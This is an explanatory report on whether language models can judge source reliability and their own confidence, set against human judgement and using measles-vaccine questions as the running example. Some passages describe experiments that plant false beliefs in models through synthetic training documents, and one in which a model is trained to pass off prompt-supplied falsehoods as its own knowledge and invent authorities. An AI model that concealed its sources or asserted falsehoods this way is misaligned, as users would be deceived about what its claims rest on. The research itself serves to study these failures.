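# Can Language Models Judge the Reliability of Their Sources? A Comparison with Human Judgement

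## What it means to judge a source, and how a language model gets its information

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them all kinds of factual questions. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) cites a poll finding that one in three adults seek health advice from chatbots. How far anyone should rely on the answers depends on how often they are right and on whether the model has what psychologists call metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own knowledge and reasoning and use the result to decide what to do next. A doctor uses metacognition when she notices that she is guessing at a dose and looks it up. Researchers disagree about whether language models have this ability, partly because "judging reliability" covers several things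 that people rarely separate.

### Three judgements in one question

Around October 2026, when Pennsylvania had more measles cases than any other US state, Ross's research centre at the University of Pennsylvania informally tested ChatGPT with the kind of question a parent might ask about whether the measles vaccine is safe. ChatGPT recommended the vaccine, gave the two-dose schedule of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and put the effectiveness of two doses at 97%. The testers also asked for key papers on the vaccine's health risks. ChatGPT replied that it would separate papers documenting real adverse effects from papers that later work had contradicted or journals had retracted, but it didn't list any papers.

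Answering the parent well takes three different judgements:

- How credible is the source? Source credibility is how far a source deserves belief, going by its identity, record and expertise and not by the content of any one claim. A reader can rank the CDC above an anonymous forum before opening either page.
- Is the claim true? Whether the vaccine causes autism depends on what happens to vaccinated children, whoever is writing about it.
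- How likely is my own answer to be wrong?

These judgements often differ. A careful agency can get a particular number wrong, an anonymous post can be right, and a person can hold a true belief without realising how weak their grounds for it are. Only the judgement about one's own answer is metacognition in the strict sense, because it is the only one in which the judge assesses their own thinking. Rating the CDC, like rating a restaurant, is a judgement about something in the outside world. A program could do it well from a stored table of reputations without being able to monitor itself.

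Still, judging a source can become metacognition, for example when the source is one's own memory. A parent who remembers "reading somewhere" that the vaccine is dangerous has to ask where the memory came from, which is a question about her own mind. A basic version of this skill is telling what one perceived from what one imagined, which psychologists call reality monitoring.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a human test of reality monitoring for six open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families. In some trials the model received a pair of words and had to copy the second. In others it received only the first word and made up a partner for it. The model then had to say whether the second word was supplied or its own. When asked within the same trial, every model identified its own words every time, which was easy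 because the word was still in the text of the trial. When the question came only after a whole block of pairs, average accuracy fell to 48% for the model's own words and 66% for the supplied ones, where guessing would give 50%.

Those averages mix runs with and without corrective feedback. Without feedback the figures were 38% and 76%, which is roughly what one would see if the models leaned towards answering that the word came from outside. The practical worry is easy to state: a chatbot that mistakes its own earlier guess for something the user said will go on to treat the guess as a given. (All six models are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so the exact percentages may not carry over.)

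Deciding how far to rely on a source also requires metacognition. A paediatrician and a first-time parent may find the same leaflet equally credible and be right to rely on it to different degrees, because the paediatrician has good knowledge to weigh against it. Each of them needs to estimate how reliable their own prior opinion is, and so does a chatbot that is given a web page.

### Monitoring and control

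*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes metacognition as a loop of monitoring and control. Monitoring is estimating how likely one is to be right, and control is acting on that estimate, for instance by checking, hedging, or declining to answer, which researchers call abstention. In the vaccine case, a chatbot with good monitoring would recognize that its figure for local measles cases may be months out of date. With good control, it would then run a search or tell the parent that the figure may be old.

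Either half can fail without the other. Liu and colleagues report studies in which models contained information that predicted their own failure, but it had little effect on their behaviour. They also complain, fairly, that the field uses the word "metacognition" for almost any procedure in which a model rereads and revises a draft. A model that rewrites every answer on instruction, whether the answer is good or bad, has shown no monitoring.

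The quality of monitoring can be judged by its calibration and its metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. For example, someone who reports 75% confidence over many questions is well calibrated if 75% of those answers are right (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high confidence is on average.

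It helps to see how far the two can diverge. Take a chatbot that answers 100 questions about vaccines and gets 80 right. If it attaches "80% sure" to every answer, its calibration is perfect and its sensitivity is nil: the parent has no way to tell which 20 answers to check. Now take a second chatbot, also right 80 times, that attaches "60% sure" to every right answer and "40% sure" to every wrong one. Its numbers are badly off, since the answers it marks 60% are always right and the ones it marks 40% never are. But its sensitivity is perfect, and a parent who learned the pattern would know exactly what to look up. (The formulas that turn these ideas into scores belong with the health tests that use them.)

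In the delayed version of the word test, Ranjan and colleagues also asked for confidence ratings from 1 to 6. Across the six models taken together, with other factors held constant, a correct answer did not predict a higher rating. The rating depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right.

### What training leaves in the weights

A model can draw on two kinds of information to answer the parent, and they differ greatly in what they reveal about sources. The first is knowledge stored in the model's weights, the numbers inside it that training fixes before any user arrives. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) uses the usual term for this knowledge, parametric memory. The second is whatever text is in the model's input when the parent asks the question.

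The information in a language model's weights comes from training it to predict the next word. Developers feed the model an enormous quantity of web pages, books and papers. At each point in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. The algorithm adjusts the same weights whether the text is a CDC page on the measles vaccine or a forum thread calling the vaccine poison. Because training rewards only good predictions, it encourages the model to record which document a claim came from only where that helps predict the next word.

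Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) write in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* that models are "often oblivious" to the sources of what they know. They tried to fix this by adding an identifier to each training document and then teaching the model to give the identifier along with its answer. Developers usually pack several unrelated documents into one training sequence to save computing time. When the model could use text from earlier documents in the same sequence, it came to associate a document's identifier with facts from its neighbours, so Khalifa and colleagues had to block access across document boundaries. With that change, and with repeated shuffled copies of the documents, the model learned to cite reasonably well. The training documents were invented biographies in simple sentences, which are very different from web text. Still, the result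 shows that models lack a record of their sources because of how developers usually train them, and that other training methods are possible.

A year later, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tested how well an ordinary commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, could answer questions and cite sources from memory. They gave it a few worked examples of answers with citations but no access to documents. On questions drawn from scientific papers, it scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, though GPT-4.1 was also the grader, which may have inflated the score. None of its citations named the right paper. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, 23% of its citations supported the claims attached to them. Huang and colleagues suspect that some of these were guesses, because a Wikipedia article's title is usually the name of its subject.

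Only one paper counted as correct for each science question, though another might have supported the answer equally well. Even so, the gap between a score of 93 and a score of zero is strong evidence that a model can have a fact without knowing where it came from. Extra training in both directions, from source to fact and from fact to source, narrowed the gap somewhat. It raised the share of correct citations on the science questions from 2.4% to 32.6% for a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B.

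Source credibility may still affect the weights. Web text is full of phrases like "according to the CDC", and a model learns those too. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that when training documents conflict, models adopt the claim that appears more often or comes from sources that look more trustworthy. A good source may well influence the model more than a bad one during training, but the model can't go back afterwards and check which sources influenced it, or whether those that looked trustworthy were reliable.

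In that paper's main experiment, Slocum and colleagues used a language model to write tens of thousands of fake documents in the style of news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all repeating the same false claim, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). For most of the claims they tried, the trained model applied the falsehood in related tasks and defended it through several rounds of debate with another model. When the researchers instead put the same claims in the model's instructions, worded as persuasively as they could, the model often used them at first but dropped them when challenged.

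Training was less effective at instilling blatant falsehoods. In one such case, a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a passage asserting the law, it correctly identified the error. The model could judge the claim, and did so when the claim appeared in the text it was given.

### What later training does to the tone

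After next-word training, developers train the model further so that it behaves like an assistant. In a common method, people compare alternative answers, and developers adjust the model towards the kind people prefer. This stage shapes the format and manner of the model's answers and how readily it hedges.

People tend to prefer answers that sound confident. Steyvers and Peters suggest that this is one reason models seldom express doubt, since training on that preference rewards a confident tone whether or not the answers become more accurate. Liu and colleagues consider the broader effect of later training on metacognition an open question. A firm, fluent sentence about vaccine safety gives the parent weak evidence of how much good material it is based on, because its tone and content come largely from different stages of training.

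### What retrieval puts in front of the model

Retrieval means fetching documents, often from the web, and placing them in the model's input before it answers. The software turns the parent's question into a search, picks some pages, and pastes in their text, usually with titles, publishers and addresses. When the model generates its answer, it can look at who published a page and when, and compare one page with another. It cannot do this for a claim it learned in training.

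Developers can also decide which sources are credible before the model runs. In September 2026, the US government launched a chatbot, America.gov, and promised "simple answers only from official government sources". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder, a physician, notes that its health answers cite agencies run by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., including the CDC. Whoever wrote the rule about official sources judged them for every user. But the rule doesn't establish whether a given claim on an official page is true, and when Gounder put 37 health questions to the chatbot, she found wrong answers as well as right ones.

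Information in the input is at least easy to attribute. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed false facts inside a marked block in the instructions to a small model, Qwen3-8B. When the unmodified model went along with one of these facts, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from. The researchers largely removed this habit, as they intended, by training the model on documents about thousands of other false facts. The trained model often presented a new false fact as its own knowledge, and in some answers it invented authorities to support it. So a model can keep track of where text in its input came from, but whether it tells the user depends on how developers have trained it.

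A model can still draw on its parametric memory when it retrieves documents, however. The two can disagree, as when the input says that something is purple and training favours green. This is called a knowledge conflict, a term that also covers two documents giving different answers. When sources conflict, the answer indicates which one the model followed, because it has to favour one of them. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a retrieved page repeats what the model already learned in training, the model produces the same sentence whether it reads the page or recites from memory, so the sentence can't show which it did.

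They tested nine models of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families for internal signs of earlier exposure to a passage. Methods that used only the probability the model assigned to the text distinguished familiar passages from unfamiliar ones barely better than chance, scoring 0.55 to 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method that compared the model's internal activity with and without the passage in its input scored 0.71 to 0.95. However, the supposedly unfamiliar passages came from Wikipedia after February 2018, and models released in 2024 had probably been trained on many of them, so the method may partly be detecting the age of the text. Even at its best, it shows only that a passage was familiar, not which supply of information a particular answer drew on.

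The parent therefore can't assume that the chatbot got its answer from the CDC page linked below it. The link is still quite useful because it gives her something to check.

### Stated and implicit confidence

The obvious way to find out a model's confidence is to ask. Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in its answer. It can be a number, as in "I'm 70% sure that one dose is enough for travel", or a word such as "probably". *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a column from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that GPT-5 rated the column's own accuracy at 92%.

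Implicit confidence is confidence that an observer infers without asking the model how confident it is. Suppose a parent asks a model how many doses of measles vaccine the CDC recommends for children, with options A (one), B (two) and C (three). Before printing a letter, the model assigns a probability to each. If B gets 0.9, the observer takes 0.9 as the model's implicit confidence in B, even though the parent sees only the letter. An observer who can't see those probabilities can ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree.

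Steyvers and Peters regard stated confidence as the real test of metacognition, because implicit confidence is read by an outside observer rather than by the model itself. Liu and colleagues add that stated confidence can match implicit confidence and still be a poor guide to accuracy. For example, a model that gives a popular myth a probability of 0.95 and says it is 95% sure has reported its confidence accurately, but it still misleads the parent.

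Ten identical answers show that the model's weights strongly favour one reply. A sound medical consensus could have that effect, but so, in principle, could a rumour that thousands of web pages copied from one another. A reader therefore can't tell from the agreement alone whether the underlying sources were reliable.

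## Three views on whether language models can judge reliability

If a language model can give the same answer whether it learned from a sound consensus or a much-copied rumour, it matters whether it can tell which one it learned from. Some researchers think it cannot, because nothing resembling metacognition happens inside a language model. Others think models have a limited ability to do this, which experiments can measure and training can improve. On a third view, a model has the ability that counts if it sorts good information from bad as well as people do, whatever happens inside it.

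### The argument from next-word prediction

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make the fullest case against the models in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude from the way language models produce text that the models "lack metacognition entirely".

Suppose a parent asks a model about side effects, and the answer so far reads "Serious reactions to the measles vaccine are". The model might give "rare" a probability of 0.7 and "common" 0.01 (these numbers are invented). It assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and this distribution is written P(· | *c*), where *c* is the text so far. The software draws a word from the distribution and adds it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution for the next position. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe this as a random walk on a graph, a network whose points are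 words and whose links carry probabilities, with the answer being the path the walk takes.

On this account, the model draws "rare" and "common" from the same distribution, where one is likelier but neither is marked as true or false. Developers can change how the software draws words, for instance by making unlikely ones even less likely, but the draw still doesn't take the facts into account. A hallucination, meaning a fluent statement with no basis in fact, is therefore not a malfunction, because the same process produces true statements. The answer is true when the likely wording happens to match the facts, or when something outside the model, such as a retrieved document, constrains it. Larger models estimate the probabilities better, which makes them more fluent but gives them no way to check what they say.

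When a chatbot prints "I'm not sure", those words come from the same distribution as all the others. People write the phrase in certain contexts and the model reproduces it in similar ones, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that it reports any inner measure of confidence. They add that a person who doesn't know can stay silent, whereas a model must always produce an output.

Metacognition is one of seven "fault lines" in the paper. Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide human judgement into seven stages, match each to something a language model does, and find a break at every one:

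- Grounding: people start from what they see, hear and sense of others, and a model starts from text.
- Parsing: people take in a situation as objects, people and intentions. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and may split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist".
- Experience: people draw on remembered events and on an early grasp of how objects and minds behave. A model has statistical associations between words.
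- Motivation: emotions and goals direct human thinking, and a model has no aims of its own.
- Causality: people ask what causes what and what would have happened otherwise, while a model relies on correlations in text.
- Metacognition: people notice doubt and can suspend judgement, and a model can do neither.
- Value: a person's judgement reflects what she cares about, and her mistakes cost her something. A model's mistakes cost it nothing.

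The items on the list are not equally relevant to judging reliability. Causality and metacognition matter much more than memories of a childhood, which have little bearing on whether a model can tell that the CDC is more reliable than an anonymous forum.

Quattrociocchi illustrates the argument in a Scientific American essay, *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026). He asks readers to imagine learning that their doctor has never encountered a body and has only picked up how a diagnosis usually sounds by reading millions of patient reports. The doctor's explanations might be as persuasive as before, but few patients would feel the same about them.

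### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the resulting condition epistemia. Plausible language replaces evaluating whether a claim is true, and readers feel they know something without having judged it. They contrast chatbots with search engines. A parent who searches for vaccine safety sees a health agency, a newspaper and a campaign site side by side, and must decide which to believe. A chatbot gives her one paragraph, which may be right, but she hasn't compared any sources. They argue that epistemia persists even when answers are accurate and calibrated, and that it becomes more dangerous as models improve, because polished answers give readers less reason to check.

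If epistemia persists even when answers are accurate and well calibrated, no measurement of accuracy or calibration can count for or against it. It also isn't quite clear whether epistemia is a property of the models or of their users. The 2025 paper locates it in the architecture of the systems and denies that it is a psychological quirk, while the Scientific American essay describes it as a flaw in how people interpret the models. The essay's version is a hypothesis about users, which researchers could test by recording how often people check what a chatbot tells them. It would also be a fair warning whatever goes on inside the models, since a parent can stop asking questions of an excellent doctor too.

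### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument is broadly right about how a model produces text. Its weak step is inferring that the model holds no information about its own reliability because developers trained it to predict words.

Training rewards a model for predicting text well but doesn't specify how, so the model can draw on any information that helps, which can include how settled a matter is. A model gives nearly all the probability to one word after "The capital of France is", but may spread it over dozens of names after "The town's first postmaster was called". Anyone who sees that spread has a reason to distrust the second answer before looking anything up. The spread is a property of P(· | *c*), the same distribution in which Quattrociocchi and colleagues find no mark of truth, so the distribution can hold a clue to reliability even if nothing in it marks what is true.

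Steyvers and Peters reproduce a result for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. On multiple-choice questions, the model assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probability is therefore an informative clue to whether an answer is right, though far from a perfect one.

The picture of a walk makes the gap easy to miss. Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, object that it suggests fixed links between words, when a model recomputes the probabilities at each step from the whole context, through many layers of processing. The formula in the original paper does include the whole context, so this objection applies only to the picture. But the formula doesn't specify how the model arrives at its probabilities, and any monitoring would have to happen in that process. A doctor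 dictating a letter also produces one word after another, and a transcript wouldn't show where she stopped to doubt herself.

The point about "I'm not sure" has a similar gap. The phrase is also only words when a person says it. It counts as a report of her state because she says it when she is unsure and mostly not otherwise. Researchers can test for a similar dependence in a model by changing its internal state and watching what it does. A team from Google DeepMind and Princeton University did so in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), and found that models were less likely to decline to answer when the team boosted internal confidence signals and more likely to when it suppressed them. The signals could still be inaccurate, even though they affected the models' behavior.

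A model that has to produce an output can still answer "I don't know". If a parent asks how many measles cases her county has today, a model that replies "I can't tell you, but the county health department can" withholds judgement and serves her well. It is fair to ask whether models do this at the right moments. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves recommend testing when a system refuses to answer or requests missing information, and there would be little point in such tests if the architecture already determined the result.

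Two parts of the sceptical case remain. First, a falsehood that has been copied many times makes the distribution narrow and the clue misleading. Second, Liu and colleagues report in their survey a suspicion that apparent self-monitoring may be a by-product of copying people who hesitate and correct themselves in print. A by-product can still be a real ability. But if it is only imitation, it should fail on questions where the training text contains nothing to imitate, and researchers can test this.

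### An unequal comparison

Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning about epistemia. They mainly object that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has a body, colleagues, institutions and a reputation to lose with a model without its search tools, instructions and users. Setting up the comparison this way creates part of the reported difference.

They also think it gives people too much credit. People reason from mere correlations, express badly calibrated confidence and fail to suspend judgement when the evidence is thin. When human knowledge is reliable, it is often because of written records, replication and adversarial review, more than because individuals monitor their own thinking. In the vaccine case, a parent who accepts the CDC's safety figures hasn't verified them, but relies on a system in which other people could have caught a mistake.

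Cabitza and Colombo still say that no plausible account of present systems supports crediting them with human-like judgement. They want to assess the whole practice around a model: who asks the questions, who checks the answers, and who is responsible for the errors. A model could be essential to that practice without judging anything itself, just as a telescope is essential to astronomy without perceiving anything.

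This view usefully corrects an idealised picture of people, but it helps less in working out what the model itself contributes. A hospital can build checks around a chatbot, but a parent using one alone at night has very few, so it matters more to her whether the model can recognise a doubtful source.

### Metacognitive myopia

A milder view is that models are considerably skilled at using information but ignore where it came from. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) uses the term "metacognitive myopia" for this problem. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler coined the term to describe people, who he argues are fairly accurate at using even large amounts of information but "almost blind" to its history and validity.

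This view draws on several findings about people. Merely asking someone whether they saw a stop sign on a drive can give them a false memory of one. Misinformation continues to influence people after they learn that it is wrong. Groups make bad choices because members keep returning to the facts they all know and neglect those that only one of them knows. Fiedler's framework attributes such errors to people's failure to ask how a piece of information reached them and whether it deserves any weight, rather than to laziness or limited mental capacity.

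Scholten and colleagues describe five symptoms in language models, ranging from crude to subtle. The crudest is neglect of source validity, which they attribute to training that adjusts the same weights for good and bad text.

The next problem is susceptibility to repetition, which this report calls repetition bias. Copies of a claim add no evidence for it, but they make a model more likely to repeat it. Scholten and colleagues cite an estimate that only 33% of online news articles are original content, and they borrow the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's image of a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that it is true. They worry that outdated pandemic safety advice, repeated everywhere at the time, could outweigh newer advice that few people reported.

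They work through an example to show that repetition can reverse a conclusion. Three collections of text discuss whether a government should raise or cut military spending. Counting each distinct argument once, there are four for raising it and six against, and six for cutting it and four against, so cutting looks better. But all three collections contain the same four arguments for raising and the same four against cutting. Of the six arguments against raising, only two appear in all three collections, and the other four appear once each. The same goes for the six arguments in favour of cutting. Now count appearances instead:

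| | Distinct arguments for | Distinct arguments against | Appearances for | Appearances against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise spending | 4 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Cut spending | 6 | 4 | 10 | 12 |

A system that responds to appearances will favour raising, although no one has added a single argument. (The example is a thought experiment, and a real model doesn't tally arguments this neatly.)

The third symptom, base rate neglect, is directly relevant to whether a model admits ignorance. Most people who don't know the answer to a question on an online forum move on without posting, so the replies come mainly from people who thought they knew. A model trained on the forum is therefore trained on many confident answers and few instances of "I don't know", even for questions that almost no reader could answer.

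Scholten and colleagues call the fourth symptom the lure of popularity, where a model may favour an option because there is more text about it. It can still favour a discredited theory that fills old textbooks over the theory that replaced it. The last symptom is confusion between levels of aggregation, where a model applies a pattern that holds for a large category to a case it doesn't fit. A parent whose child has an immune disorder, for example, might receive an answer that is correct for children in general.

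Most of this is theory, illustrated with invented cases and earlier studies of bias, some of which examined systems much simpler than a modern chatbot. Scholten and colleagues also overreach when they argue that, because every training text shapes the weights, the model in effect treats every text as true. Training on a forum thread makes the model better at continuing forum threads, which is different from endorsing them. Slocum and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that trustworthy-looking sources have more influence in training, which fits poorly with the idea that every source counts the same.

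Myopia was first described in people, so finding it in models doesn't by itself distinguish them from people. Scholten and colleagues conclude that it is more severe in models but also easier to correct, because evolution has hardwired it in people, whereas engineers can alter a program. But they give no common measure of myopia in people and models to support the claim about severity.

One solution they suggest is for developers to build source validity into the numbers that represent words, so that models are less likely to produce text from untrustworthy sources. But they reasonably question how anyone could determine the reliability of countless sources in advance. They also see promise in a 2022 experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, who trained a model to estimate the probability that it could answer a question correctly. The estimates were accurate for familiar kinds of task but poor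 for new ones.

### A partial ability that training can improve

We would expect that mixture of success and failure if Steyvers and Peters are right. They think models have some metacognitive abilities, which overlap with human ones but don't match them, and that much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from how researchers measure these abilities.

One team concludes that models lack the metacognition that medical reasoning requires, and another finds that models can predict which problems they are likely to solve. Both may be reporting accurately, because some teams measure implicit confidence, which tends to track accuracy more closely than the stated confidence that others measure. Two teams could therefore ask the same model the same questions and reach opposite conclusions.

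Steyvers and Peters compare implicit confidence with evidence from animals. Rats wait longer for a food reward when they are more confident in a decision, so researchers can measure their confidence without a verbal report. The pattern resembles the confidence that people report in words. In one method that borders on self-report, researchers have the model answer, ask it whether the answer is true, and read the probability it gives to the word "true". Steyvers and Peters class this method as implicit because the researcher still reads the confidence from that probability.

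Most measures of metacognitive sensitivity can also mislead, because they rise when more answers are correct. A model can seem to have become better at spotting its own mistakes when it has only become better at trivia. One comparison found that models and people were about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but it didn't correct for how many each got right. The similarity may be partly due to the measure.

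The comparison they draw between people and models looks like this in outline:

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing confidence | Do so readily on many subjects, often with too much confidence | Also tend to be overconfident; without extra training, their stated figures have limited power to separate right answers from wrong |
| Where confidence comes from | Perhaps from how consistently the same answer comes to mind, or from a separate second look at the answer | Observers infer it from word probabilities or consistency; a separate self-evaluation may not happen unless a prompt asks for it |
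| Training | Some evidence of better calibration, none of better sensitivity | Can improve both, with partial transfer to other subjects |
| Control | Direct their own learning and choose when to rely on outside aids | Can use tools such as search engines and calculators |
| Introspection | Privileged access to at least some of their own thinking | Limited signs, such as predicting their own behaviour better than another model's |

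Language models translate between words such as "likely" and numerical probabilities much as people do on average. But when they interpret an uncertain statement, they are worse than people at separating the speaker's belief from their own. This is a problem when they have to weigh sources. If a parent writes that her sister is fairly sure the vaccine is risky, the model should take "fairly sure" as a description of the sister's confidence, whatever the model itself believes about the vaccine.

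The row on training has the most surprising contrast. Feedback can make people less overconfident overall, but Steyvers and Peters find no evidence that it helps them tell their right answers from their wrong ones. With training, models can improve at both. If that holds widely, we can infer little from a deficiency in today's models about what future models will be able to do.

Sceptics can draw a strong reply from the same research. Training a model to put a number on its confidence in one answer didn't help it with the closely related task of choosing which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and training on the second task didn't help with the first. A person who is 90% sure of the vaccine schedule and 50% sure of the year the vaccine came out can immediately say which answer she would rather bet on. If a model can't do the same, its training may have taught it to attach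 suitable numbers to answers without giving it any general access to what it knows.

Steyvers and Peters can reply that human metacognition is also partly specialised. Some of its processes serve only memory or only perception, while others seem to serve both. Still, a failure to transfer between two ways of asking about the same knowledge seems more troubling than a failure to transfer between subjects.

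The newer survey by Liu and colleagues, which Steyvers co-wrote, supports the word "partial", describing models' metacognitive sensitivity as generally weak to moderate. Some commercial models did better than people on particular tasks, such as predicting American football results, but those experiments tended to use fewer than 50 examples. The survey also reports that GPT-5 could describe how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision about as well as people can, while the earlier GPT-4o could not. Unqualified claims that models have or lack such an ability can therefore go out of date within a model generation.

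The partial view mostly leaves out other people's reliability. Its evidence concerns how well a model's confidence matches the accuracy of its own answers. A model could become excellent at that and still give a polished anti-vaccine site more weight than it deserves.

### Judging by results

Perhaps none of this matters if the sorting is good enough. The clearest recent statement of a similar view is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in *Nature*. They argue that current systems already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. When we assess other people, they write, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). We go by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and they see no reason to demand more of a machine.

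They use a series of increasingly demanding tiers rather than a single test, according to Johnson's account for the University of California. The first tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next expert performance such as doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and the last revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In early 2026 they judged that the leading models had met the first two. They answer the objection that models hallucinate by arguing that the problem is shrinking and that people also have false memories and biases, which they often assert with confidence.

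Their subject is general intelligence, but the argument extends to sources. We call a librarian a good judge of sources because she recommends sound ones and warns readers off bad ones, and we don't need to examine her brain to decide this. Suppose a chatbot steers parents to good evidence on vaccines and flags the retracted study as reliably as the librarian does. For the parents, this sorting is what protects their children. It would look like a double standard to deny, purely because of what the chatbot is made of, that it can judge sources.

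Critics answer that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite an example in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without. They could do this even with pictures they had never seen, yet few would say they had an abstract understanding of what a person is.

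In the comments on the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that a system could give good answers without any intelligence. In principle, an enormous look-up table could list a good reply to every possible typed question. Maudlin also denies that it is biased to treat people and machines differently, because knowing how a system came about should affect what we take its behaviour as evidence for. A glance is normally enough to tell that something in a grocery shop is fruit, but it would no longer be enough if the shopper learned that many people had been working hard to make things that merely look like fruit.

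Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He argues that the known mechanism by which models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour, so there is no need to infer understanding. Anyone claiming that models have general intelligence would have to show behaviour that the mechanism alone can't explain. This standard is odd, because if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour entirely in terms of neurons, we would have to stop calling people intelligent.

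The underlying disagreement is about what intelligence is. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* identifies the premise behind the *Nature* commentary as functionalism, roughly the idea that anything that performs the right function has the corresponding mental ability. The essay rejects this and describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, with an impulse to raise and resolve doubts. By that definition, a system that sorted sources correctly without ever doubting would not count as intelligent.

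For judging sources, though, we can get quite far without settling the definition, because the process affects where the results will be wrong or missing. A look-up table of reputations would rate the CDC and a notorious hoax site correctly, but it couldn't rate a site that opened last week, and it would still rate an agency as reliable after the agency's standards had collapsed. A supporter of the results view can accept all this and ask for harder tests. The critics' best evidence is itself a difference in results. To show that models and people judge news outlets differently, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite an experiment by Loru and colleagues in which the models stayed confident where people held back. So the results view is most convincing when "results" covers unfamiliar sources and well-placed doubt as well as the final rating.

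### Four questions that divide the views

Quattrociocchi and colleagues contrast models with a person who notices her doubts and can suspend judgement. On the results view, a model passes if it performs as well as people do. Both positions depend on what people do when they see a vaccine claim online. If people judge such claims poorly, the contrast with models is weaker, but a model that only matches people is also less useful.

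A model might rate an outlet highly because it has information about the outlet's record of accuracy, or because approving words tend to appear near the outlet's name. These usually lead to the same rating for famous outlets, but to different ratings for new sites, impostors that copy a respected name, and institutions whose reputation is out of date. The argument from next-word prediction implies that models should rate these sources inaccurately.

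A model may call a website unreliable when asked directly, but still repeat the site's claims when the page appears in its input. We would expect this if models have metacognitive myopia, in which repetition counts for more than the quality of the source. In terms of monitoring and control, the model would assess the source but fail to act on its assessment. A parent who doesn't ask for a rating would benefit from that assessment only if it affected the answer.

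*Does confidence carry information about the model's own state?* The partial view requires that a model's confidence predict its errors better than an outsider could from the questions alone. Lower confidence on the questions the model gets wrong isn't enough, because obscure questions are harder for nearly everyone, and an outsider could predict many of the errors from the wording. If a different model, shown only the questions, predicted the errors just as well, the confidence would measure how hard the questions were and would provide no information about the model that expressed it.

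## How people judge sources and vaccine claims

A parent who reads online that the measles vaccine causes autism might compare the claim with what she already knows, think about who posted it, or look it up elsewhere. Psychologists have measured how well people do these things. People do worse than the person the sceptics describe, who notices her doubts and suspends judgement, but better than popular worries about gullibility suggest.

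### Ways of checking a claim

Often she has to judge a memory. Source monitoring means working out where a remembered piece of information came from, and the reality monitoring in the word-pair test is one kind of it. The psychologist Marcia Johnson argued that people mostly infer the source from details that come back with the memory, such as a voice, a room or the look of a web page, rather than storing a label that names it. If the parent remembers a giraffe poster and the smell of disinfectant, she probably heard the claim at the clinic. Such details can fade while the claim remains, so she may remember that the vaccine is supposed to be dangerous but forget that she read it on a site she didn't trust. The false memory of a stop sign is a similar failure, in which people mistake something a questioner mentioned for something they saw.

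When the source is in front of her, she can ask whether it is competent and whether it is honest. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues named this checking "epistemic vigilance" in 2010. The answers to the two questions can easily differ. A worried friend may be honest about the vaccine but know little about it, while a supplement seller may know a good deal but have a reason to mislead. As part of this vigilance, people also test the claim itself against what they already believe. This works well for someone who knows a lot of immunology, but badly for someone whose beliefs came from the same forum as the claim.

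People are bad at judging honesty from a speaker's manner. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, cite research in which people detected lies no better than chance, because most of the signs they rely on are uninformative. People judge sources better by reputation. In the United States and Europe, people's trust ratings of news outlets correlate strongly with those of fact-checkers.

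People also take account of how many others agree. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, each participant judged 60 claims in a simulated social media feed. Nearly everyone was more inclined to accept a claim when all the posters supported it than when two supported it and two opposed it. The effect was stronger for claims that can be known to be true or false. Relying on agreement is reasonable if the posters formed their opinions independently, but four people who have all read the same article provide little evidence beyond the article itself.

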